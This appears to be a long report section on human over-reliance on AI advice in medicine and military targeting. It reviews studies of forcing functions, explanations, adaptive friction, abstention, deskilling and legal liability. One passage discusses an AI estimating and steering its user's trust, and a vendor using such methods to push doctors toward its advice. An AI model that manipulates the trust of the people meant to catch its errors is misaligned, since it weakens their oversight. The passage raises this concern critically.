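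A hospital could test its staff in the same way. It could add old scans to a radiologist's worklist, each with a confirmed diagnosis and a deliberately wrong AI result. Suppose the AI is wrong on 10 of every 1,000 scans. Adding 20 planted errors would triple the number the radiologist sees. The hospital would know immediately how many of the planted errors the radiologist missed, but it might take years to find out how many of the 10 real ones were missed.

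The results would measure vigilance directly but only roughly. A radiologist who caught 40 of 50 planted errors would have an estimated catch rate of 80%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. That estimate is precise enough to reveal a serious problem but not to rank colleagues with similar scores.

The hospital would also need to plant cases in which the AI is right and the radiologist is likely to disagree. Otherwise, a radiologist who rejected all of the AI's advice would get a perfect score. Planted errors could push radiologists toward this. Wolfe's group later found that when targets are rare, people mainly become more willing to answer that nothing is there, without getting much worse at telling targets from harmless objects. Making errors more common should therefore lead people to catch more of them but also raise more false alarms. With both kinds of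 planted case, the hospital could calculate the two shares that Schemmer and colleagues proposed and see whether its staff were getting better at judging the AI's advice or just rejecting more of it.

Planting test cases would work best where people read images from a list and a few extra cases harm nobody. A false alert in a real patient's record could lead to a dangerous treatment, so emergency staff would have to practice in simulations, where they know it is a test. Planted cases also take time away from patients, and staff may learn to recognize them. An airport screener only has to spot a weapon, while a doctor often has to decide whether a recommendation suits a particular patient, so the method may help doctors less than it helps screeners.

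### Losing the skill that doubt depends on

People need some skill of their own to recognize bad advice. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell even among the most experienced radiologists, from 82% to 46%, but it fell much further among the least experienced, from 80% to 20%.

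If working with AI erodes this skill, a human check gradually becomes less useful. In the earlier example of an AI that misses 10 tumors, an independent radiologist with a 90% detection rate would miss one of those 10. If that rate fell to 70%, the radiologist would miss three.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for such a decline at four Polish clinics. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, the clinics introduced an AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen. They used it on some days and not on others. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients they examined without it in the three months after. Each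 of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such decline in Norway. The study followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted patients with at least one growth of 5 millimeters or more.

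| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The studies counted different growths, so only the changes within each row are comparable. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more growths while they had the AI. After it was removed, their detection rate, adjusted for differences between patients, was not significantly different from their starting rate. So there was no clear sign that using the AI had damaged their skill or lastingly improved it.

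The Polish results have several possible explanations besides loss of skill. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) notes that inspection time could strongly affect how many adenomas doctors find. The patients examined without AI in the second period were also slightly younger, and younger patients have fewer adenomas, though Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age.

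The middle column of the table adds to this doubt, because it shows that even with the AI on, the Polish clinics found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than before they got it. If the AI had harmed only the doctors' unaided work, the detection rate with AI should have held steady or improved. Either the doctors had become less attentive whether the AI was on or off, or something else had changed at the clinics. The fall was also largest at the two clinics that had started with the highest rates, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by chance.

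If AI did cause the decline, it may have done so by making doctors less motivated and less focused when they worked without it, as Budzyń and colleagues suspect. "Deskilling" may then be the wrong word, since doctors with an average of more than 27 years of experience are unlikely to forget how to find an adenoma in three months. Lower motivation and focus could also reconcile the two studies, as Pedersen and colleagues suggest. The Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, and their attention may have recovered. However, the Norwegian results for experienced doctors are compatible with a fall of about five percentage points, so the study can't rule out a smaller lasting loss.

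Pedersen and colleagues also cite a study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline in the three years after AI was introduced. But doctors naturally improve over that long a period, which could hide a loss of skill. Overall, the evidence for lasting damage to skill is weak, and the evidence for a temporary loss of attention rests mainly on one study with serious confounding.

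Having people regularly work without the AI may not be enough to preserve their skills. The Polish doctors already had days without it, and if the AI caused their decline, those days did not prevent it. Withholding an accurate AI from real patients can also make their care worse. Sánchez proposes regular audits of how well clinicians do without AI, but nobody has tested this yet. A hospital could run the audits on old cases with known outcomes, so that doctors practice unaided without withholding the AI from current patients.

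## Which interface designs make people check AI advice?

A change to the screen acts at the moment of decision, whereas people have to remember their training, often months later and during a busy shift. Designers have tried making people think before they see the advice, explaining the advice, slowing people down when they seem too trusting, and hiding advice that is probably wrong. Each of these has helped in some experiments, but a design that helps in one task can do harm in another.

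### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing function is an interface step that makes a person think before accepting advice. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt hasty judgments. The evidence from medicine is mixed. According to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, a checklist improved medical students' diagnoses in one set of case scenarios, but training students to use forcing strategies did not reduce their errors in another.

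In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) built forcing steps into an AI's interface and tested them with 199 US adults recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replaced it with something similar in flavor but lower in carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested replacements and showed how much carbohydrate each would save. It was right on 75% of the meals. On the rest, it missed the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else.

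The researchers tested three forcing designs:

- Answer first: people made their own choice, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer.
- Wait: people saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.
- Ask: the suggestion stayed hidden unless people clicked a button to see it.

Other participants either saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately or worked without the AI. The table shows how well people picked the ingredient to replace.

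| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Designs that forced people to think cut over-reliance by a quarter. But when the AI was wrong, people using these designs still did much worse than people who had no AI, and their accuracy across all meals barely changed. Accuracy rose by 19 points on the three of every 12 scored meals where the AI was wrong, but the table implies that it fell from about 72% to 67% on the other nine. That tradeoff could still be worthwhile where following bad advice does much more harm than rejecting good advice.

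The benefit was also smaller on the complete task, which included choosing the best replacement. Over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance. The three designs did not differ detectably, so the experiment doesn't show whether answering first works better than simply waiting.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex than the simple ones. On average, they liked and trusted the forcing designs only slightly less, and those differences could be due to chance. But when the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the systems they liked and trusted least. A hospital that chose software by surveying its staff could end up with the version that helps them catch the fewest errors.

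Buçinca and colleagues also compared participants with higher and lower "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys hard thinking. Forcing reduced over-reliance from 77% to 57% in the higher group and from 50% to 37% in the lower group, where the change was not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that forcing mostly helps people who already like to think hard. The evidence for this is weaker than those figures suggest, because when the AI was wrong, both groups became much better at finding the right ingredient, by 21 and 17 points. A clearer gap appeared only on the complete task, where the gains were 9 and 3 points. The higher group also trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the lower group did.

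### When answering first backfires

A newer experiment found the opposite effect. In *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), 298 people imagined working in a university support office and predicted which students would drop out. An AI gave a prediction for each of 15 students and was right about 11 of them. Half of the participants saw the AI's prediction immediately, while the other half answered first and then saw it. The second group accepted the AI's wrong predictions significantly more often, whether or not the AI explained them.

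Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already put effort into a case were more open to the AI's advice. The result rests on only four wrong predictions, so it may depend on those particular students. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that answering before seeing the AI's advice protects people from its mistakes.

The two experiments may have had different results because their tasks differed. In the meal experiment, someone who had studied the photograph could see that the AI had missed an ingredient. In the other, people had no similar way to see that a prediction about a student's future was wrong. People who answer first can compare their answer with the AI's, but they still need a way to tell which is better.

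Other results are just as divided. Spillner and colleagues cite a study in which veterinary radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less often, and another in which answering first improved people's performance. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs did not reduce the AI's influence on judgments about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In the diagnosis trial in *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), clinicians who gave their opinion first were no more accurate than those who saw the AI's first. The drone experiments also used a two-step workflow, but most participants still deferred to the robot.

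One dependable benefit of having people answer before they see the AI's advice is a record of what they thought on their own. A hospital needs that record to find out whether its staff are correcting the AI or copying it. Spillner and colleagues recommend the two-step workflow mainly for this purpose, while a system is being evaluated, and suggest that a one-step workflow may suit everyday use better.

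### Why explanations can persuade

People often treat an AI's explanation as a sign that the AI knows what it is doing, although in theory the explanation lets them see when its reasoning is bad. Buçinca and colleagues draw this lesson from the work of Bansal and colleagues (2021), whose law-school questions were discussed earlier. Seeing an explanation can make people trust and follow an AI more, even if they don't examine it.

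It is also easy to produce an explanation for a wrong answer. For one of the adaptive friction experiments described below, researchers had a language model write three or four sentences supporting every possible answer to each question, right or wrong. A reader learns little from plausible reasons for one answer if equally plausible reasons were available for another.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* measured the effects of an AI's answer and its explanation separately. People solved visual puzzles in three stages: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either written text or a heatmap marking the parts of the image that most influenced the AI's answer. People became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer. Their confidence rose only when they saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy further.

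In a 2023 study of clinicians diagnosing patients with help from a deliberately biased AI, Jabbour and colleagues found that explanations did not help the clinicians avoid the AI's errors. One reason may be that people don't read explanations closely. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that many participants in an online experiment spent very little time on them.

Explanations can still help. Strong and colleagues found 53 healthcare studies that prominently featured explanations or expressions of uncertainty. Thirty-eight reported that these made the AI easier to interpret and improved diagnosis, while 22 found that the format mattered, with some styles adding mental effort or encouraging over-reliance. Some studies found both.

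### Explanations that are cheap to check

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports five studies with 731 people. According to *AI Watchdog*'s summary, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone.

Finding the way out of a maze can take several minutes, but if an AI draws its route on the maze, anyone can see within seconds whether the line crosses a wall. If the AI only describes the route in a long paragraph, checking it may take as long as solving the maze, so most people will either trust the AI or ignore it without checking.

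Many medical explanations resemble the paragraph more than the drawn route. A heatmap on a chest X-ray shows the doctor where to look, but the doctor still has to decide whether the shadow there is a tumor. In the Henderson case, the note "assumes normal kidney function" beside the recommended fluid dose would have been a much better explanation. A nurse looking at a dialysis catheter could have rejected that assumption immediately, even without knowing anything about how the AI worked.

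Designers can also split one large judgment into several smaller ones. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) tested this by letting people who were checking factual claims inspect the AI's intermediate steps as well as its verdict. The benefit depended on how well they judged those steps. Splitting up a diagnosis would have the same limitation, because a doctor who can't tell whether a step is sound gains little from seeing it separately.

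### One recommendation or several options?

Showing people several options might make them think, whereas they may just copy a single recommendation. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with 228 US critical care physicians. The physicians chose fluids and drugs to support blood pressure in up to six difficult sepsis cases. Each saw one of three kinds of AI advice and also treated one case without the AI. A panel of five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment in advance.

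| What physicians saw | Chose a treatment the experts rated best | Would have done so by always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw the plainest advice, a single recommendation, did best. They did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid, but their advantage over physicians without AI could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that any format improved on having no AI.

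The AI's advice in these cases was poor, as the last column shows. Physicians who saw a single recommendation still chose its exact plan more often than unaided physicians did, and the increase was about as large for poor advice as for good. But when the advice was poor, many of them picked a treatment one step away from it, such as a little more fluid or a lower dose of a drug. These neighboring treatments were far more likely to be among the best than treatments further away. Sivaraman and colleagues call these adjustments "advice adaptation" and think a recommendation that looks wrong may prompt doctors to reconsider the case. A few physicians wrote that the AI had made them think harder.

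This is encouraging, but it looks much like the anchoring that misled the pathologists. Settling near the AI's answer helps if the best treatment is close to it, but does harm if the AI is completely wrong. The experiment does show that a longer list doesn't automatically improve thinking. Several physicians found the AI's conflicting options confusing, and 23 wrote that they would rather see what to do than what not to do.

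### Adding friction only when it is needed

A forcing step that appears every time slows people down even when they are already careful, so adaptive friction appears only when a person seems likely to misjudge the advice. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested this approach with laypeople answering school science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms. Each person worked through 30 problems. On each one, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, and answered again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

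Doctors' trust in the AI predicted whether they accepted its diagnosis on the next problem. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher.

The researchers then changed what the AI showed according to the person's last rating. If trust was below 5, the AI added reasons for its answer. If trust was above 8, it added reasons why the answer might be wrong. Compared with the same AI without these additions:

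- Supporting reasons at low trust reduced under-reliance by 13% to 31%.
- Counterarguments at high trust reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23%.
- A 10-second pause after the advice at high trust also reduced over-reliance, though only laypeople tested it.
- A 10-second message that the AI was "thinking", shown before the advice at low trust, made no clear difference.

Showing counterarguments on every problem helped less than showing them only when trust was high, and showing supporting reasons on every problem made the doctors' diagnoses worse. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who constantly see explanations run into many misleading ones and stop taking any seriously.

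The paper's main result is a reduction of up to 38% in inappropriate reliance, which is the rate of over-reliance plus the rate of under-reliance. The 38% is the best of several comparisons and covers only moments when trust was low. The supporting reasons helped most with an overconfident AI, which only laypeople used. People shown the reasons also had to wait 15 seconds before answering. No group had the wait without the reasons, so part of the benefit may have come from the delay.

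In a smaller test, 60 laypeople answered science questions with help from a real language model, Llama 3.1. Half of them saw the adaptive explanations, which reduced over-reliance from 56% to 42% when trust was high and under-reliance from 65% to 44% when trust was low. Both effects are large enough to matter, but even with the explanations, people with high trust still followed about two in five wrong answers.

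This would be difficult to put into practice because the participants rated their trust after every problem and always learned the right answer, and an emergency doctor can do neither. Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to infer people's trust from signs in the interaction, such as how often the AI had recently been right, but none of their methods could reliably detect when trust was high or low.

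High trust also doesn't justify adding friction when the AI deserves that trust. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) used a better trigger, an estimate of whether the person or the AI was more likely to be right about each case. Three designs based on this estimate reduced over-reliance without increasing under-reliance, and people made better decisions. The estimate requires data on each person's accuracy, which few hospitals are likely to have.

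### Should an AI manage its user's trust?

Holbrook, whose call for consistent doubt began this discussion, has since proposed that AI help prevent overtrust. In *Human-Aligned AI Must Counter Overtrust* (2025), he and Wagner argue that people tend to trust AI too much, so AI will often need to estimate how much its user trusts it and counter any excess. This would relieve people of monitoring their own trust, which they do badly because they seldom notice when they are deferring. Unlike a uniform discount, this approach would encourage doubt only in those who needed it.

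The obvious objection to letting the AI decide when the doctor should be wary is that it would be managing the person who is there to catch its mistakes. It will give no warning about the mistakes it doesn't detect, and those are the ones for which the doctor matters most. An AI that misreads a scan with high confidence will also rate the doctor's trust in it as justified.

The same methods can raise trust when it should stay low. Supporting reasons make a doubtful user more willing to accept advice, and a company that profits when doctors follow its product's advice has a motive to show those reasons too often. Srinivasan and Thomason warn against using such methods to manipulate people and recommend telling users that the AI is tracking their trust. They also note that a company worried about legal liability might focus more on preventing over-reliance than under-reliance. Its product might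 then too often discourage doctors from following good advice.

One reply is that every interface affects trust, even a plain one that never changes, so the choice is who controls the effect. This is a fair point, and it suggests a compromise in which the hospital decides when friction appears, based on things the AI can't influence, such as a patient on dialysis, a new scanner or a disagreement with the doctor's first answer. The hospital could also log every prompt and check whether the prompts led to better decisions. The objection is much weaker against this arrangement than against an AI that judges how much its user should trust it.

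### Withholding advice

An AI can also withhold advice that is likely to be wrong and leave the case to a person. Researchers call this selective prediction or abstention. They usually estimate its benefits by assuming that when the AI withholds advice, people decide just as they would have without the AI.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 hospital clinicians. They assessed real cases of acute respiratory failure, in which a patient can't breathe well enough. Its three common causes are pneumonia, which is treated with antibiotics; heart failure, treated with drugs that remove fluid; and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease treated with steroids. A patient may have more than one at once, so an AI scored the likelihood of each separately. For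 one group of clinicians, it hid the scores that were probably wrong and displayed a message saying that it "defers to you".

For the conditions that the AI got wrong, clinicians working alone made the right treatment decision 62% of the time, while those who saw the wrong scores did so 50% of the time. Hiding the scores recovered part of this loss, but clinicians who saw the message left significantly more patients without a treatment they needed than clinicians working alone did, especially if they had never used AI in their practice. They may have taken the hidden scores to mean that nothing was wrong, even though everyone had confirmed beforehand that this was not what it meant. Jabbour and colleagues point out that in respiratory failure, missing a treatment may do more harm than giving an unnecessary one.

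A real system would probably do worse, because the researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which scores to hide. About 89% of the hidden scores were wrong. Hiding a wrong score can at most prevent the 12-point drop in accuracy that clinicians had when they saw it. If seeing a right score would have raised their accuracy by 13 points, from 62% to 75%, then more than 52% of the hidden scores must be wrong for hiding them to help (13 ÷ 25). An AI whose confidence figures are accurate is right at least half the time on a yes-or-no question, even when its confidence is lowest. If it hid only its low-confidence answers, at most half of them would be wrong, just short of the 52% needed, and clinicians would still see its confident errors.

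The calculation changes if uncertain advice does particular harm, as it did among the radiologists that Agarwal and colleagues studied. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a proposal by one of those researchers, Pranav Rajpurkar, to divide cases between radiologists and the AI. The AI would read the cases it is confident about, so nobody would check those for mistakes. Clinicians would handle the rest and see the AI's help only when they were unsure themselves.

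Withholding some advice also affects how readily people accept the rest. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), people made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that either always gave advice or sometimes withheld it. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted more of the selective AI's advice, apparently because they found it less tiring, while those who considered themselves less knowledgeable tended to accept less.

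Fewer interruptions could help experts who stop using a tool as a shift wears on. But the AI in this experiment stayed silent at random and its advice was always sound, so accepting more of it could only help. The experiment can't show whether the same people would also have accepted more bad advice, which is the danger if a selective AI seems more trustworthy than it is.

### A screen for an emergency room

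Suppose a 74-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department struggling to breathe. The doctor gives her oxygen immediately, since no screen should delay treatment she clearly needs. While the X-ray loads, the doctor takes a few seconds to mark each of the three common causes as likely, unlikely or unsure. The doctor thinks heart failure is likely and the other two are unlikely.

The AI's assessment then appears. It rates COPD as unlikely and pneumonia as likely, and it recommends antibiotics. Below this single recommendation are the two findings it relies on most, a temperature of 38.9°C and a shadow at the base of the right lung. The doctor checks the temperature in seconds and finds that the thermometer reads 36.9°C, so someone mistyped the number. If the patient had had a fever, the same check would have given the doctor a reason to reconsider pneumonia.

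Because the doctor and the AI disagree, the screen also shows the best argument against the AI's answer: fluid from heart failure can cast a similar shadow. The hospital chose disagreement as the trigger for showing this argument, and the AI can't turn it off. The doctor uses an ultrasound scanner to look for fluid in the lungs and see how well the heart is pumping. This provides new evidence, which a second look at the same X-ray would not.

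For heart failure, the AI gives no score because the X-ray is blurred. The screen displays a note that this is not evidence against heart failure and requires the doctor to choose whether to treat it, rule it out or test further. The ultrasound shows fluid in both lungs and a weak heartbeat, so the doctor gives a drug to remove the fluid. Requiring a choice is meant to prevent the undertreatment that Jabbour and colleagues found, but nobody has tested whether it does. Clinicians in their study undertreated patients even after reading a similar explanation of the missing score.

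The evidence for this screen is uneven. Professionals tested the single recommendation and the withheld score on realistic cases. Some doctors tested the counterarguments, but in groups of only about 20. The strongest results for forcing people to think come from laypeople choosing ingredients, and the pause has been tried only on science questions. Raees and Papangelis found the same imbalance across the field in their review of 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, 20 of which used novices. Seven of the 22 reported that the design or other measure they tested improved reliance, five that it made reliance worse, and six that it had no clear effect.

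None of these experiments tested a protective design on professionals who were short of time. The physicians in the sepsis experiment took a median of 106 seconds per case but had no deadline. Rosbach and colleagues put pathologists under a countdown, but their interface had no safeguard against wrong advice. Repeating that experiment with a forcing step for half of the pathologists would show whether they still think first with only ten seconds or just click through to the AI's answer.

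## Do working conditions and the law leave room for doubt?

A well-designed screen is little help to someone who isn't allowed to act on what it shows. In Henderson, Adam Hart saw the dialysis catheter, understood what it meant and said so, but his supervisor still told him to follow the protocol. To act on a doubt, a person needs time to check the advice, information that could show it is wrong, authority to go against it and some protection from punishment afterward. Employers, commanders and courts control most of these.

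### Patriot and AEGIS

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. A Patriot battery tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, identifies them and can fire at them. In automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it, while in semi-automatic mode a person must approve each shot. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that the system was in semi-automatic mode in some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, so a soldier had approved each attack on a wrongly identified target.

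The Army had given its crews little reason to hesitate. Its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default because a crew has very little time to stop a ballistic missile. Critics said training consisted of rote drills and neglected judgment. Patriot also had a strong reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, blamed a series of human and machine failures, including an operating philosophy, displays and software that did not suit the mission.

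The default made more sense against ballistic missiles than when many friendly aircraft were flying. A system that mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a threat will make about four such mistakes in 40,000 flights. When real attackers are rare, most of the system's warnings may be false, and a crew trained to react at once has no chance to find out which ones are.

The US Navy's AEGIS system has very similar automation, but Kahn and colleagues found that the Navy used it differently:

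| | Army Patriot | Navy AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred practice | Automatic engagement by default | Decisions by people |
| Identifying a target | The system identifies it, and the crew can confirm or stop the attack | Several qualified officers and sailors take part |
| Training | Fast reactions and trust in the system | Warnings that the equipment may be faulty |

In a 1991 training manual, the Navy warned sailors that the equipment for recognizing friendly aircraft, which sends a radio query and waits for a reply, might not be working. If no reply came, sailors were to get as many aircraft as possible to go and look. This check was independent because a pilot's eyes don't fail for the same reasons as a radio. But if time was short and the right reply hadn't come, sailors were to assume the contact was an enemy. That default could kill friends when there was no time to find out whether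 the equipment had failed.

The comparison shows that the same kind of automation can leave people with a large part in the decision or almost none, depending on the default, the staffing and the training. It can't show which service's approach is safer, because shootdowns of friendly or civilian aircraft are too rare to compare statistically, ships and land batteries face different threats, and the Navy had its own disaster with the *Vincennes*.

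### AI targeting in 2026

Patriot crews judge objects already in the air, but the US military now also uses AI to find targets to attack. Its best-known program, Project Maven, trains algorithms to recognize people, vehicles and other objects in drone video and satellite images. The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, combines these detections with other intelligence on one display. ABC 17 News reports that in March 2026, within weeks of the first US strikes in that year's war with Iran, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said the software was in use across the entire department. He showed how it can identify a possible target and queue it for commanders to consider, a process that had previously taken eight or nine separate systems.

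The military's case for this is mainly about speed and volume. Retired general Joseph Votel told Task & Purpose that he favors using AI in target selection because it can process huge amounts of data much faster than people. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from ARI, a group that advocates AI safeguards, accepts that there is a serious case for such systems, since a force that observes, decides and acts faster than its enemy has an advantage. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said in remarks broadcast by Democracy Now! that AI helps leaders make smarter decisions and that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

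Retired Air Force general David Deptula likewise told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the process of choosing and striking targets and AI that controls it. That distinction matters, but the Patriot crews who approved attacks on friendly aircraft also formally made the final decision. Witnesses at a September 2026 congressional hearing warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

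Approval can become a formality without anyone intending it. Suppose ten officers each review proposed targets for eight hours a day. With 80 targets a day, each target gets an hour. If AI raises the number of proposals to 800 and the commander wants them all decided, each gets six minutes. But if AI took over the routine searching and the commander kept to 80 targets, the officers would have more time for each one. A faster system doesn't have to make approval hastier, but it will if commanders use all the time it saves to strike more targets.

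Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that evaluations of AI models give little information about how the systems will perform in a military hierarchy under time pressure, and that they miss over-reliance and the gradual loss of human skill. A model could score well on a set of images and still be part of a targeting process in which nobody catches its errors.

A deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran, has become part of this debate. The military was using AI in the same war, but that doesn't show that AI selected the school or that officers approved a recommendation without checking it. To call the strike a case of automation bias, we would need evidence of what a system recommended and what people did with the recommendation. Outdated intelligence and other problems that predate AI can also lead to wrong targets, and they call for different remedies.

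More detail is available about a 2019 strike in Syria, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, draws on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Maven detected a vehicle that US personnel had missed near the compound, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, known as Barakat, who says they were farm laborers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim.

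If Barakat is right, the algorithm correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was in deciding what the vehicle meant. A measure of Maven's accuracy at finding vehicles would have counted this as a success, and doubting the detection wouldn't have helped. The commander needed information about who was inside and enough time to get it.

Shabibi also examined Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven in December 2017, and found that civilian harm increased and no evidence that the AI had reduced it. This is a fair challenge to the claim that AI makes strikes more precise, but it doesn't show that AI caused the increase. The Trump administration had loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017, and the number of strikes that used Maven remains classified. Researchers would need to know which strikes used the AI to separate its effect from that of the looser rules.

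Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it* reports that the military, when asked about 2024 strikes in Iraq that reportedly used AI and killed civilians, replied that it was not possible to determine whether AI had been involved. Without a record of AI's involvement, nobody can find out whether officers trusted it too much, doubted it too much or were misled by something else. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, November 2026) lists questions for lawmakers to put to defense officials about AI in targeting and the protections for civilians. The most useful answers would be figures on how long reviewers spend on each recommendation, how often they reject one, and how often a later investigation finds that they were right to reject it.

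### The dispute over Lavender

The best-known claim about hasty approval concerns Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew partner Local Call published an investigation based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described a system called Lavender, which had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The officers said the military had checked a sample of the system's results and found them about 90% accurate.

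The Israeli military disputed this. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one, and that the system in question was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said analysts had to check independently that each target met the requirements of international law.

Both accounts could be partly true. Officers under pressure can skip an independent examination that the rules require, and the 20 seconds could be one officer's final look at a file that others had already examined. The officers' testimony is valuable because they were describing their own work, but six people can't establish how the whole military approved its targets. Logs showing which evidence each reviewer opened, and for how long, would settle much of the disagreement.

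If the officers' figures are right, the check they described was almost useless. At 90% accuracy, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people would not have been militants. Confirming that a target was a man would have ruled out the women among them and almost nobody else. A 90% probability would also barely meet the earlier hypothetical commander's threshold for firing, which was calculated without counting anyone else in the building.

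### When disagreeing with the AI leads to court

Doctors usually have more time than officers in a war, but they have to think about lawsuits. If a radiologist overrules an AI and is wrong, the AI's correct answer becomes evidence for the patient. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues tested how much this matters by presenting two hypothetical malpractice cases to more than 1,300 people acting as jurors. In one, a radiologist missed a brain bleed on a scan and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage; in the other, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died.

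Bettelheim reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026) that when the AI flagged a problem that the radiologist missed, jurors sided with the patient 72.9% of the time in the brain case and 78.7% in the cancer case. They did so less often when the AI had also missed it, even though the radiologist made the same mistake. Bernstein warns in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that missing something an AI found could be legally worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

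It is sometimes fair to hold the AI's warning against the doctor. A correct flag gave the radiologist a second chance to find the bleed, and a radiologist who carelessly ignored it deserves more blame than one who had no warning. But a jury will struggle to tell a careless rejection from a careful one, because it sees only the cases that ended badly.

Suppose an AI flags 100 scans, and for each one the radiologist finds a good reason to think the mark is harmless, such as an old scar that also appears on earlier scans. Given that reason, each patient has a 1% chance of cancer, below the 5% threshold used earlier for ordering another test. The radiologist is right to send all 100 home, but about one of them will have cancer, and that patient is the only one likely to sue. The jury will learn that the AI flagged the cancer and the radiologist overruled it, but will hear nothing about the other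 99 patients.

A radiologist who expects this may order a test for everyone, which would catch the one cancer but also lead to 99 unneeded tests. At the earlier ratio, with a missed cancer nineteen times as bad as an unneeded scan, the extra testing would do about five times as much harm as it prevented. Bernstein likewise worries about "defensive medicine", in which doctors order scans and exams to protect themselves, raising costs and making patients anxious.

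The incentive also weakens scrutiny of an AI's all-clear. If the AI reports nothing and the radiologist agrees, a jury is more likely to excuse a missed finding. Automation bias is reportedly strongest when the AI's result is reassuring, so doctors have less legal reason to look again when they are already least inclined to.

Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they were told the AI's error rate, which makes sense because the rate helps them judge whether rejecting a flag was reasonable. In the earlier tumor example, 99 of the AI's 108 flags were false. A jury that knew this would understand why a competent doctor might reject one, although it could still ask why the doctor hadn't ordered a cheap test first. Error rates could therefore help protect doctors who doubt an AI, as well as help them decide when to doubt it, provided that the developer or the hospital has measured those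 rates.

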